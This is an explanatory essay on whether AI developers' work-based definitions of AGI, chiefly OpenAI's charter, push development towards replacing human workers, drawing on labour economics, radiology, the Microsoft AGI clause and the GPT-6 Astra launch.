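# AGI defined by human work: AI developers' stated targets and whether they commit development to replacing people

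## Work, tasks and what it means to replace a worker

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do a very wide range of things at or above human level. No exact definition is generally accepted, but several leading developers describe what they are building by comparing it with human work. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, prefers the term "powerful AI". His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. According to *AGI*, a briefing by the AI evaluation group METR, Google DeepMind, Elon Musk's company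 xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek have also said that they intend to build AGI.

If success means a machine that does the work better than a person and without the person, as these descriptions suggest, then a company pursuing success seems to be trying to replace the person. Whether that follows depends partly on what a job is and on what has happened to people when machines took over some of their tasks.

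### Tasks and jobs

A task is one piece of work with a result, such as deciding whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. A job is the set of tasks and responsibilities that an employer pays one person to handle. Checking X-rays for pneumonia is part of the job of a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical images. In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, which detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists. A year earlier, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, had said that "people should stop training radiologists now".

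Hospitals kept training radiologists. *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, a September 2025 article by the researcher Deena Mousa in Works in Progress, reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology posts that year, 4 percent more than in 2024. Radiologists' average income had reached $520,000, up 48 percent since 2015.

One reason is that radiologists do more than read scans. A study that followed radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on tasks like supervising scans, explaining results to other doctors and teaching trainees. But that figure probably understates how much of a typical radiologist's work is exposed to automation. A reader of Mousa's article pointed out that the total includes meals and personal time, as well as teaching and hands-on procedures that many radiologists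 never do. For a radiologist who mainly reads scans, reading may well fill most of the working day.

Some simple arithmetic shows why the share matters. Suppose AI takes over a share *s* of the working time behind each unit of output, and staff spend the freed time on whatever is left. Suppose also that the service gets cheaper or faster, so that people want *D* times as much of it. Then:

*new staff = old staff × (1 − s) × D*

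If *s* is 0.36, demand has to rise by about 56 percent to keep everyone employed. If reading scans is really 60 percent of the job, demand has to rise two and a half times, and at 90 percent it has to rise tenfold. This is only a first approximation, since it ignores wages and quality and assumes that the leftover work grows in step with output. (Teaching, for one, doesn't.)

Demand for scans has grown before by roughly the smaller of those amounts. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27 percent more productive with plain X-rays and 98 percent with CT scans within a year. Nobody laid off radiologists. Results came back faster, doctors ordered more scans, and imaging per insured American patient rose 60 percent between 2000 and 2008.

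Amodei gives farming as a similar example. While machines did 90 percent of the work, farmers could do ten times as much of the remaining tenth, and their wages rose. Then combine harvesters and tractors took over nearly all of the work, and farm employment collapsed. In the formula, too, no plausible growth in demand would preserve the job as *s* approaches 1.

Automation can take over part of a job and leave fewer people doing the rest, as happened with travel agents. Online booking took over searching for flights and issuing tickets. *The task is not the job*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano in Silicon Continent, cites figures that put employment in the trade more than 60 percent below its peak around 2000. The agents who stayed moved upmarket and began to charge planning fees. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000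 to 99 percent in 2025.

Garicano's explanation is that the tasks in a travel agent's job could be separated at low cost. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks, in which AI can either assist with one of them inside the job or supply it separately while a person does the other. The paper calls the bundle weak when separating the tasks costs little, in which case AI narrows the human job. When separation is costly, the bundle is strong and AI improves the work without removing the worker. Garicano's essay lists what makes separation costly. Customers may have unpredictable needs, so that constant handoffs between machine and person cost more than they save. Doing one task may make a person better at another, as when a radiologist reads a scan better after talking to the patient. Banks, regulators and clients also want someone to hold responsible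 when a joint product goes wrong.

The effect on workers also depends on which tasks are automated. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks once did much the same routine work, checking figures and compiling tables, until computers took it over in both jobs. Wages then rose for the accounting clerks and fell for the inventory clerks, according to research by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson that Harford (2025) recounts in *Whose job is safe from AI?*. Gans explains their mechanism in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. Automating the easy part of a job leaves harder work that fewer people qualify for, so pay can rise while employment falls. Automating the expert part leaves work that more people can do, so pay can fall while employment rises. The number of tasks automated therefore doesn't predict either pay or employment.

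Firms can also redraw jobs. Gans imagines a hospital where AI reads the images. The hospital might keep one broad clinical job that combines consulting with other doctors and overseeing the AI model, or split the two duties between different specialists. Radiologists are already moving some way towards oversight. According to Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology*, they increasingly have to judge an AI system's readings and pick out the rare wrong ones. That is hard to do well. One study found that even experienced radiologists became much less accurate when the AI gave them a wrong prediction.

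Amodei and Garicano disagree about how long any of this will protect people. Amodei argues that AI developers look for the tasks their models fail at and train the next model on them, so the gaps that workers used to move into may close within months. Garicano accepts the technical progress but objects that nobody can sue an AI agent or fire it in a way that satisfies an angry client. Better test scores alone are unlikely to settle the disagreement, because Garicano's objection is about what institutions will let machines do rather than what machines will be able to do.

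### Replacement and augmentation

Replacement happens when AI does work that somebody used to be paid for and no person does that work any longer. Augmentation happens when AI makes a person's own work more productive or valuable while the person continues to do and direct it. Both can occur at once at different levels. If AI reads the routine scans and the radiologist spends the time saved with patients, AI has replaced the radiologist at a task and augmented the radiologist in the job. In economics, *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) similarly analyses technology by how it divides tasks between machines and people, and compares the tasks that labour loses with the new ones it gains.

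The same AI product can help workers do more or replace some of them. A coding agent, for example, is a program that takes an instruction in ordinary language and then writes, runs and corrects software by itself. A firm that buys one can build more with the staff it has, or build the same amount with fewer people. Amodei calls the first option "innovation" and the second "cost savings". He expects the market to produce both, and thinks an AI company has some room to steer its customers towards innovation.

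Firms using AI have both cut and hired developers. Gumroad's chief executive told The Information that the online marketplace had steadily cut its number of human developers over two years of heavily using the coding products Cursor and Devin. *Big Tech is laying off developers. My company just hired its first* (Collie, 2026) describes a small data firm that hired instead. Both are anecdotes from chief executives, and neither shows what would have happened without AI.

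*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides better evidence, using records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms. Because the firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, the researchers could compare adopters with firms that had not yet adopted them. Coding productivity rose, but software output and employment did not change to match. In the case of agents, the researchers trace this to a bottleneck in code review, where colleagues check a change before accepting it. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent more changes back for revision.

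Meta, the owner of Facebook, planned to replace workers with AI agents but later dropped part of the plan. *220 Per Cent More Code* (SmarterArticles, 2026), which retells a Reuters investigation, reports that under the January 2026 plan, agents would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and that executives modelled cuts of up to 60 percent in some teams. Meta laid off about 8,000 people in May but cancelled a second, probably larger round. *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* (Shanklin, 2026) says the company cancelled it because the AI wasn't good enough.

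Even the layoffs that went ahead may not count as replacement, because firms can cut jobs to pay for AI without AI taking over the work. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) distinguishes these cuts from those that firms make because AI does the work. It places Meta among the firms cutting jobs to pay for AI, since the company was planning large layoffs while committing $600 billion to data centres and AI researchers.

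A product's design seems to influence how people use it. In its June *Economic Index* report, Anthropic (2026) compared chat and Cowork, its agent for office work, with Claude Code, its coding agent. People who wanted a blog post typically went through 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, whereas in Claude Code they typically gave one instruction and let the model do the rest. Some of this difference arises because Claude Code users tend to choose stronger models, but a gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that ran on the same model. Delegating a task is not the same as replacing a worker, because the person who delegates the blog post may be the one employed to write it, and may keep that job.

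### Capability and deployment

Capability is what a system can do, and deployment is what people and firms use it for. In radiology, deployment has lagged far behind capability. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 700 radiology models, but according to a 2024 estimate, only 48 percent of radiologists used AI at all. Limited capability explains part of this low use, because some models perform up to 20 percentage points worse on scans from hospitals other than the one that supplied their training data.

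The rest had to do with regulation and liability. A tool that reads scans without a doctor must meet a much higher regulatory standard than one that assists a doctor, and many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that no physician has reviewed. Works in Progress describes IDx-DR, a screening tool for diabetic eye disease and one of the few systems cleared to work alone. It accepts only adults with no earlier diagnosis, and it must reject blurred images and refer those patients to a human. Its maker must also accept liability for its mistakes.

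However, fitting AI into an existing organisation is expensive, and Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that firms are therefore more willing to pay for it when they can automate a whole job and not just a task. If that is right, deployment could stay modest for years and then speed up once AI can do the last few tasks in a job. Amodei also accepts that adoption will lag behind capability, but thinks the lag will "merely buy us time", partly because new companies with few employees can displace slow incumbents.

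### Definitions, goals and forecasts

People arguing publicly about AGI often conflate definitions of what would count as AGI, goals for what a company is trying to build, and forecasts of what it expects to happen. OpenAI's charter contains all three within a few lines. In it, OpenAI defines AGI by comparison with human work, says it will try to build AGI directly, and calls the timeline uncertain.

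What one can fairly accuse a company of depends on whether it is stating a forecast or a goal, and whether it is talking about tasks or jobs. Amodei has predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He offers this forecast as a warning, and the same essay proposes ways to reduce the harm. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, said that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. This is also a forecast, but it is about tasks, so it doesn't by itself imply anything about how many lawyers or accountants will have work.

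Developers' goals also change while their published definitions stay the same. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, set out the company's plans as of June 2026. One goal is an "automated AI researcher", a system that would carry out more and more of the research process. They forecast cautiously that by March 2028 AI systems "may" do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its own staff. They also write that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want". That could be a real limit on the goal or reassurance that commits OpenAI to nothing, and the sentence alone isn't enough to tell which.

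### The question of commitment

The question, then, is whether stating a target in terms of human work pushes development towards replacing people. To say that a target commits a developer to replacement need not mean that anyone has promised it. A target could make replacement more likely through its wording, through what the company trains and measures, through contracts that refer to it, or through competition to reach it first. The argument that it does so needs three premises:

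1. The target describes AI that does work in place of people, and not AI that helps people do it.
2. Having such a target changes what the company builds.
3. Firms that can get the resulting systems will use them instead of people.

Each premise could fail independently. A definition might serve only to measure progress, or a company might train whatever sells and mostly ignore its charter. Customers might also buy a system capable of a whole job and still keep the person. The evidence from radiology bears only on this third premise, and only for AI that does part of a job, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic describe systems that could do far more of a job.

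## OpenAI's charter definition, phrase by phrase

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, when it was a young non-profit research organisation. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" in the same sentence in which it committed to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The charter is still on the company's website, unchanged.

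OpenAI promised in its charter that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. Estimating that chance requires first deciding what counts as success, and each phrase of the definition leaves part of that decision open.

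### Earlier definitions

People had defined machine intelligence by the work it could do long before OpenAI did. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, defined AGI as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can reason with general knowledge, and that can serve in almost any industrial or military operation "where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". Machines qualified if they could "replace human brains in tasks" like running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle, even if they weren't conscious or designed like a brain. Gubrud worried about arms races because a war machine that ran without people would not be limited by their fatigue, mistakes and resistance to fighting senseless wars. Gubrud also expected wage labour to "evaporate" as one of the organising principles of the world.

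Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, credits the researcher Ben Goertzel with introducing the term around 2007, as a contrast to "narrow" AI that can do only a few things, such as play chess. But the term is at least ten years older, since it appears in Gubrud's paper. OpenAI's definition is closer to Gubrud's, which is about standing in for a person, than to Goertzel's contrast, which is about the range of things an AI can do.

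The nearest forerunner is the "employment test" that Nils Nilsson, one of AI's early leaders, proposed in 2005. Nilsson wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, with a test of whether AI programs could do the jobs that people ordinarily do. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes his claim that human-level AI would imply that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated". That is very close to "most economically valuable work", but OpenAI cited neither Nilsson nor Gubrud in the charter, so the resemblance doesn't establish where its wording came from.

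Nilsson was more explicit than OpenAI in some ways. The article calls for general-purpose systems that can learn any of thousands of jobs, and argues against automating work with many special-purpose programs. Nilsson also softened the test partway through. It first required AI programs to perform people's jobs, but later required only the capability to automate those jobs, according to MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), an explainer from an AI safety research institute. The change was made partly because many jobs would probably disappear anyway, as making whips for horse-drawn carriages had.

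### "Highly autonomous systems"

The phrase "highly autonomous" distinguishes the charter's target from a very good tool. A spreadsheet outperforms any bookkeeper at addition, but somebody has to decide what to add up. Of all the phrases in the definition, this one gives the most support to the premise that OpenAI's target is AI that works in place of people.

The word "autonomous" is harder to apply to a system that needs approval. Suppose an AI agent writes changes to a company's software, and an engineer has to approve each one before it takes effect. If the engineer regularly catches serious mistakes, the agent can't yet do the work by itself. If the engineer approves everything, and the approval step exists only because an insurer requires it, the agent is already doing all the work. The company could find out which is true by comparing reviewed changes with a sample of unreviewed ones.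 The charter doesn't settle whether an agent counts as highly autonomous when approval is a formality.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, keep autonomy separate from capability. They grade systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they handle, and treat autonomy as a choice about deployment, which people should make with the risks in mind. This seems the better approach for a definition of ability. If autonomy meant permission, a government could put off AGI indefinitely by requiring a human signature on everything, without any model getting worse. (Permission does matter a great deal for who stays in charge, so anyone who reads the charter this way needs some other means of keeping track of it.)

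"Highly" has no threshold either. An agent that works well alone for a day and then loses track of what it was doing could handle many tasks but few jobs. METR uses the term more precisely, to mean AI that could take over the great bulk of non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on complex projects that last for months.

The charter's definition uses the plural "systems", which raises the question of whether a thousand narrow systems, each the best in the world at one occupation, could together count as AGI. MIRI imagines a "Kludge AI" that combines many narrow programs and can't transfer what it learns from one domain to another. If engineers extended it until it covered most paid work, it would meet the letter of OpenAI's definition, because the word "general" appears in the term but not in the explanation of it. Nilsson's educable systems could learn a new kind of job when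 it appeared, whereas somebody would have to build another part for the kludge.

### "Outperform humans"

Work can be better, faster or cheaper, and these don't always go together. Say a translator takes two days over a manual, charges $400 and makes one mistake, while an AI model takes a minute, costs 50 cents and makes three. A toaster manufacturer might well prefer the model, but a hospital translating the instructions for a ventilator probably wouldn't. OpenAI gives no rule in the charter for trading quality against speed or price, so it is unclear whether the model has outperformed the translator.

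Cost matters especially for replacement. Hardly anyone would buy an AI system that outperformed a person on quality but cost ten times the person's wage. A system that did slightly worse work at a hundredth of the wage could still take most of the business.

It also isn't clear which humans AI is being compared with. In its own usage, METR compares AI with experts. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" that a machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person would. A judge designs several days of work that a remote employee could do at a computer. For instance, the judge might train the machine as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls, giving it feedback along the way.

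"As well as" is a weaker requirement than "outperform", but even matching skilled people across most occupations would be extraordinary. MIRI suggests making the employment test precise by listing economically important jobs and choosing a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's licence. It concedes that this would be a bit unfair, since probably no human could pass the exams for any long list of jobs. An AI system that was exactly as good as the average accountant at accounting, the average lawyer at law and so on would have a wider range of skills than any person who has ever lived. Read strictly, the charter definition would still exclude this system, because it would match people at their jobs without outperforming them.

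Whether an AI system outperforms humans also depends on the tools those humans use. Many people now do their jobs with AI, so an employer considering replacing someone has to compare AI working alone with a person using AI. A system could outperform workers without AI but not workers with it, and in some occupations there may no longer be any workers without it. The charter predates ChatGPT and doesn't indicate which comparison OpenAI had in mind.

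### "Most"

Imagine an economy of 100 workers. Thirty work remotely at computers and earn $100,000 each, and 70 do manual work for $40,000 each. An AI system now outperforms all of the remote workers and none of the manual ones. It covers 30 percent of workers, which isn't most of them. Its share of pay is:

*(30 × $100,000) ÷ (30 × $100,000 + 70 × $40,000) = $3.0 million ÷ $5.8 million ≈ 52%*

So the same system is AGI if one counts pay and falls well short if one counts people.

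The result by pay is also easily reversed. If competition from AI pushed the remote workers' pay down to $90,000, the system's share of all pay would drop to 49 percent, and it would no longer count as AGI. To avoid this, the measure would have to use wages from a fixed starting date.

OpenAI's word "work" could also mean either tasks or whole jobs. If every job consisted of ten equal tasks and AI outperformed people at nine of the ten in each, it would cover 90 percent of tasks but no complete job. The remaining task may keep a person employed, as with the radiologists who still have to sign off on scans. Nilsson's abstract refers to tasks, but in the passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, Nilsson proposes measuring progress as a fraction of jobs.

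### "Economically valuable work"

Both forerunners of the charter definition included physical work. Gubrud wrote of mines and aircraft, and *Robo Habilis* describes a well-known robot challenge, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, as a special case of Nilsson's test. METR leaves physical work out. OpenAI's phrase doesn't exclude it, since manual work plainly has economic value, but people who discuss AGI often have only computer work in mind. In the example above, leaving out the manual workers would raise the AI system's share from 52 to 100 percent.

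Unpaid care raises a similar problem. Someone who looks after an elderly parent at home does the same work as a paid carer, but there is no wage to measure its value. Suppose six people in the example do this, and the work of each is worth $40,000 a year, the same as a manual worker's. Counting their work raises the total value to $6.04 million and lowers the AI system's share to just under half, so whether the system qualifies as AGI depends on whether unpaid care counts.

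Whether AGI means replacement depends most on how the definition treats jobs that don't exist yet. New technology has often created new tasks for people while taking over old ones. If "most economically valuable work" means the work people did in 2018, AI could meet the definition while nearly everyone was doing new kinds of work. If it means whatever work is valuable at the time of the test, new work that people do better than AI would count too, and AI would meet the definition only when it outperformed people at most of the work that was valuable by then. The wording allows both readings, but the second comes much closer to describing replacement.

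### OpenAI's other wordings

OpenAI has not always described AGI in terms of work. In a statement on preparing for AGI, written after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI defined it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Unlike the charter's definition, this one mentions neither autonomy nor work. A system that answered every question very well but never acted on its own might meet it, but would fail the charter's. In the same statement, OpenAI hoped that AGI would be "an amplifier of humanity" and listed job displacement among the questions that society would have to face.

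The change of wording doesn't make AGI easier to recognise. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, asked several questions about it in the magazine Information Age, starting with "Which humans? Smarter at what?" Johnson also asked what tools and memory the AI system would have during the comparison. Most of these questions apply to "outperform" too, although the charter definition does specify that the comparison is about work.

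In a magazine profile in September 2023, Sam Altman compared AGI to "a median human that you could hire as a coworker". According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI*, critics took this to mean that AGI would effortlessly replace people of middling skill. This standard is probably much lower than the charter's. The median person can't do most skilled jobs, so AI could match that person and still be worse than the specialists who do most of the best-paid work. Altman's phrase also compares AGI to an employee more directly than the charter does, because it mentions hiring.

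The mission statements in OpenAI's tax filings for 2016 to 2024 make no such comparison and do not define AGI by work. The American tax authority requires non-profits to describe their mission every year, and Willison (2026) collected OpenAI's answers in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*. The 2016 filing gives its goal as advancing "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2021 OpenAI replaced "digital intelligence" with "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and said that it would develop and deploy safe AI itself, rather than help the world build it as it had previously wanted. By 2024 it had cut the statement to one sentence, saying that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Willison points out that the tax authority can use these statements to judge whether a non-profit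 is keeping to its mission, which gives them legal weight.

OpenAI's April 2026 principles contain no definition either. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, repeats the mission and says that the company wants to put "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible. The document mentions economic value, but describes users as the ones who "accomplish increasingly valuable tasks". Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, reads it as a move away from AGI as the company's main concern, and notes that it omits the promise to stop competing with a safer project. In November 2026, Altman and colleagues proposed limits on superintelligence in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, and framed those limits in terms of how capable AI becomes "relative to people".

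The charter's eleven-word definition is therefore not the one fixed aim of everything OpenAI does, but it is still the company's most specific published statement of what AGI means. OpenAI has kept it while changing much of what surrounds it.

### A definition that leaves work out

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by mental ability rather than by work, as an AI system that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". It measures this using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, which psychologists derived from about a century of statistics on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Ten broad abilities from the theory each count for a tenth of the total score, and a system that scores 100 percent is AGI. Each ability is divided into narrower ones, with sample questions that anyone can put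 to an AI system and grade by hand. Long-term memory storage, for example, carries four points for learning associations, three for remembering things like the gist of a story, and three for exact recall.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
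| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can hide gaps like this, since a system could score 90 percent overall and still have a kind of amnesia. They are also wary of workarounds, such as giving a model an enormous amount of text to read at once because it can't remember what it did yesterday. Under the charter's definition, however, a workaround that gets the work done is as good as the missing ability. The researchers say this one is expensive and breaks down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If so, a test based on work would eventually expose the gap too.

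In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, so readers can infer little from the table about newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

*A Definition of AGI* is more precise than the charter about which humans to compare AI with, but less clear about autonomy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several families of AGI definitions, rates this approach highly for specifying a well-educated adult and for building on a century of test design. But it finds that the definition doesn't state whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it at every step. A model could conceivably score 100 percent even if it acted only when prompted.

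Hendrycks and colleagues state that they are measuring "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and that their score doesn't directly predict automation. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and more cheaply than people, "rendering human labor economically obsolete". OpenAI's definition falls somewhere between the two. Like Replacement AI, it is about work, but it doesn't require systems to be cheaper than people, and it covers "most" work rather than "almost all" tasks.

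### Whose values, and why measure work at all

Johnson objects mainly that the charter definition contains "a value judgement". What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation, institutions and what a society chooses to reward. Johnson argues that the phrase favours productivity over care, ethical judgement, responsibility and democratic reasoning, and asks why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence.

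In the example of the hundred workers, counting by pay gives each remote worker two and a half times the weight of each manual worker, and gives unpaid carers no weight unless somebody decides to include them. That is hard to defend if the definition is meant to capture intelligence, because a nurse's work takes just as much intelligence in a country that pays nurses badly.

But a definition that leaves out work still involves a value judgement, because anyone who combines many abilities into one verdict has to weight them. Hendrycks and colleagues gave hearing the same weight as reasoning, and they acknowledge that other weightings would be reasonable. OpenAI's phrase takes its weights from the market, so at least AI researchers don't choose them.

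The best case for the charter definition is that people can observe work and already have ways of judging it. Adams and colleagues had a similar practical reason for adopting Nilsson's goal. They thought human intelligence was too varied to measure completely and in detail, so they settled for a high-level goal that researchers could agree on. MIRI's author also leaned towards the employment test, after recalling how badly chess had failed as a yardstick. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor", but the computers that went on to beat the best players could do little else. A test that covers most paid work is much harder to pass with a single narrow skill.

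The definition also tracks how AGI will affect people's lives, which is what most people want to know about it. MIRI's author describes Google's driverless car as relying on a series of "cheats", such as mapping almost every road in advance. That is a fair reason to doubt that the car is intelligent, but a taxi driver could still lose work to it. Hendrycks and colleagues object that economic value is a poor sign of general intelligence, because a narrow product like the iPhone can bring in billions. This objection works against a profit target, such as the $100 billion that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly discussed. It is much weaker against the charter definition, because no phone outperforms people at most of their work.

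How closely the definition corresponds to social impact depends on how people use the ability it describes. "Highly autonomous" and "outperform humans" describe AI that could work in place of people, and to that extent the charter supports the first premise of the argument about replacement. Whether anyone will use AI that way is a separate question, which Nilsson deliberately set aside by testing for the capability to automate jobs. In the charter, OpenAI promises to use its influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, but it doesn't say who will be employed. OpenAI could therefore keep the definition and still write, in June 2026, that it didn't want to automate everything.

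An employer in the hundred-worker economy might keep all 30 remote workers after AI outperformed them, because clients wanted a person to answer for the results. If work is measured by pay, the AI system would be AGI even though nobody had lost a job. Another employer might replace all 30 with a system that did worse work at a hundredth of the cost. If "outperform" refers to quality, that system wouldn't be AGI.

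## Who decides whether AGI has been reached, and by what measure

Job losses alone can't show whether AI meets OpenAI's charter definition, so someone has to judge how AI compares with people. Until April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract that depended on such a judgement. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave his personal verdict at a press briefing that September. Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere have also given AI models the kind of work people are paid for and asked human judges to compare the results with professionals' work.

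### The AGI clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it needed a lot of money for computing but didn't want to change its focus by building a product, so it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement through OpenAI's public statements. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI alone could decide whether it had achieved AGI until the companies changed the terms in October 2025.

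The clause gave OpenAI and Microsoft opposite interests, because OpenAI could free itself from the licence by declaring AGI, and Microsoft could then lose access to the technology just as it became most valuable. A definition as loose as the one in OpenAI's charter would have made a lawsuit likely.

In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement set a financial threshold for AGI. According to documents OpenAI had given to investors, it would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder describes this threshold as an addition to a test much like the charter's. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

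The $100 billion profit threshold makes sense as a contract term, because Microsoft would lose its rights only once OpenAI had systems capable of repaying it. It works less well as a measure of AGI. If five companies all had systems that outperformed people at most work, competition might push prices close to running costs, leaving none of them with profits near $100 billion. The reported wording also refers to the ability to generate profits, so someone might still have had to forecast OpenAI's earnings rather than check its accounts.

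In October 2025, the companies agreed that OpenAI could no longer make the final decision on whether it had reached AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to verify its claim (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would end Microsoft's exclusive rights, including the requirement that outside developers access OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. It would also end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. But Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, so it had much less to lose than under the original clause.

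OpenAI's announcement didn't include the names of any panel members or the test they would apply. In February 2026 the two companies said only that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same.

The clause disappeared on 27 April 2026, apparently as a by-product of a dispute about cloud computing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, OpenAI wanted to offer products through Amazon's cloud service, and Microsoft was concerned that this would breach their contract. Under the new terms, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, however far the technology advances. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a cap, and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause is dead. Nothing in the published terms depends on whether OpenAI has reached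 AGI, so nobody decides that for the purposes of this contract any longer.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Four months later, on 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate browsers, spreadsheets and other software much as a person does. "For me personally, I do think we're there," Brockman told reporters, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026). He added that in a couple of years people would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". The briefing ended with the words "Welcome to the AGI era".

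Brockman did not formally announce that OpenAI had reached AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Asked whether OpenAI was officially declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted by the technology writer Siegler. Siegler himself thinks that AGI had become a marketing term and that OpenAI had nothing to lose by using it as one. The end of the clause does seem to have made such talk less risky for OpenAI. Before April, a formal declaration would have sent the question to a panel, with money depending on the answer.

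OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been more dismissive of the term before the launch. According to Information Age, he told the Sources podcast that AGI had no good definition and was an "irrelevant marketing term". He also said that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that formally declaring it would have no significance. He said people at OpenAI talked much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence" than about whether they had reached AGI. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) noted in August 2025 that Altman had already stopped finding the term useful, only months after suggesting that AGI was imminent.

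Some people outside OpenAI accepted Brockman's claim. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, a major OpenAI partner, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, doubted that Astra had matched all human mental abilities, and was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He agreed with Altman that AGI was a marketing term, but thought OpenAI needed to "achieve" it to keep raising money. OpenAI was then preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of more than $852 billion.

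Walsh's test is reasonable for a definition based on mental ability, but that isn't the charter's definition. Few people are paid for what an eight-year-old can do, and a system could fail at some of those tasks and still outperform accountants at accounting. Rebecca Johnson, whose criticisms of OpenAI's wording came up earlier, raised an objection that applies more widely. She didn't think Astra had achieved AGI, because no definition or test was stable enough to support that judgement. By the same reasoning, though, nobody could firmly deny that it had.

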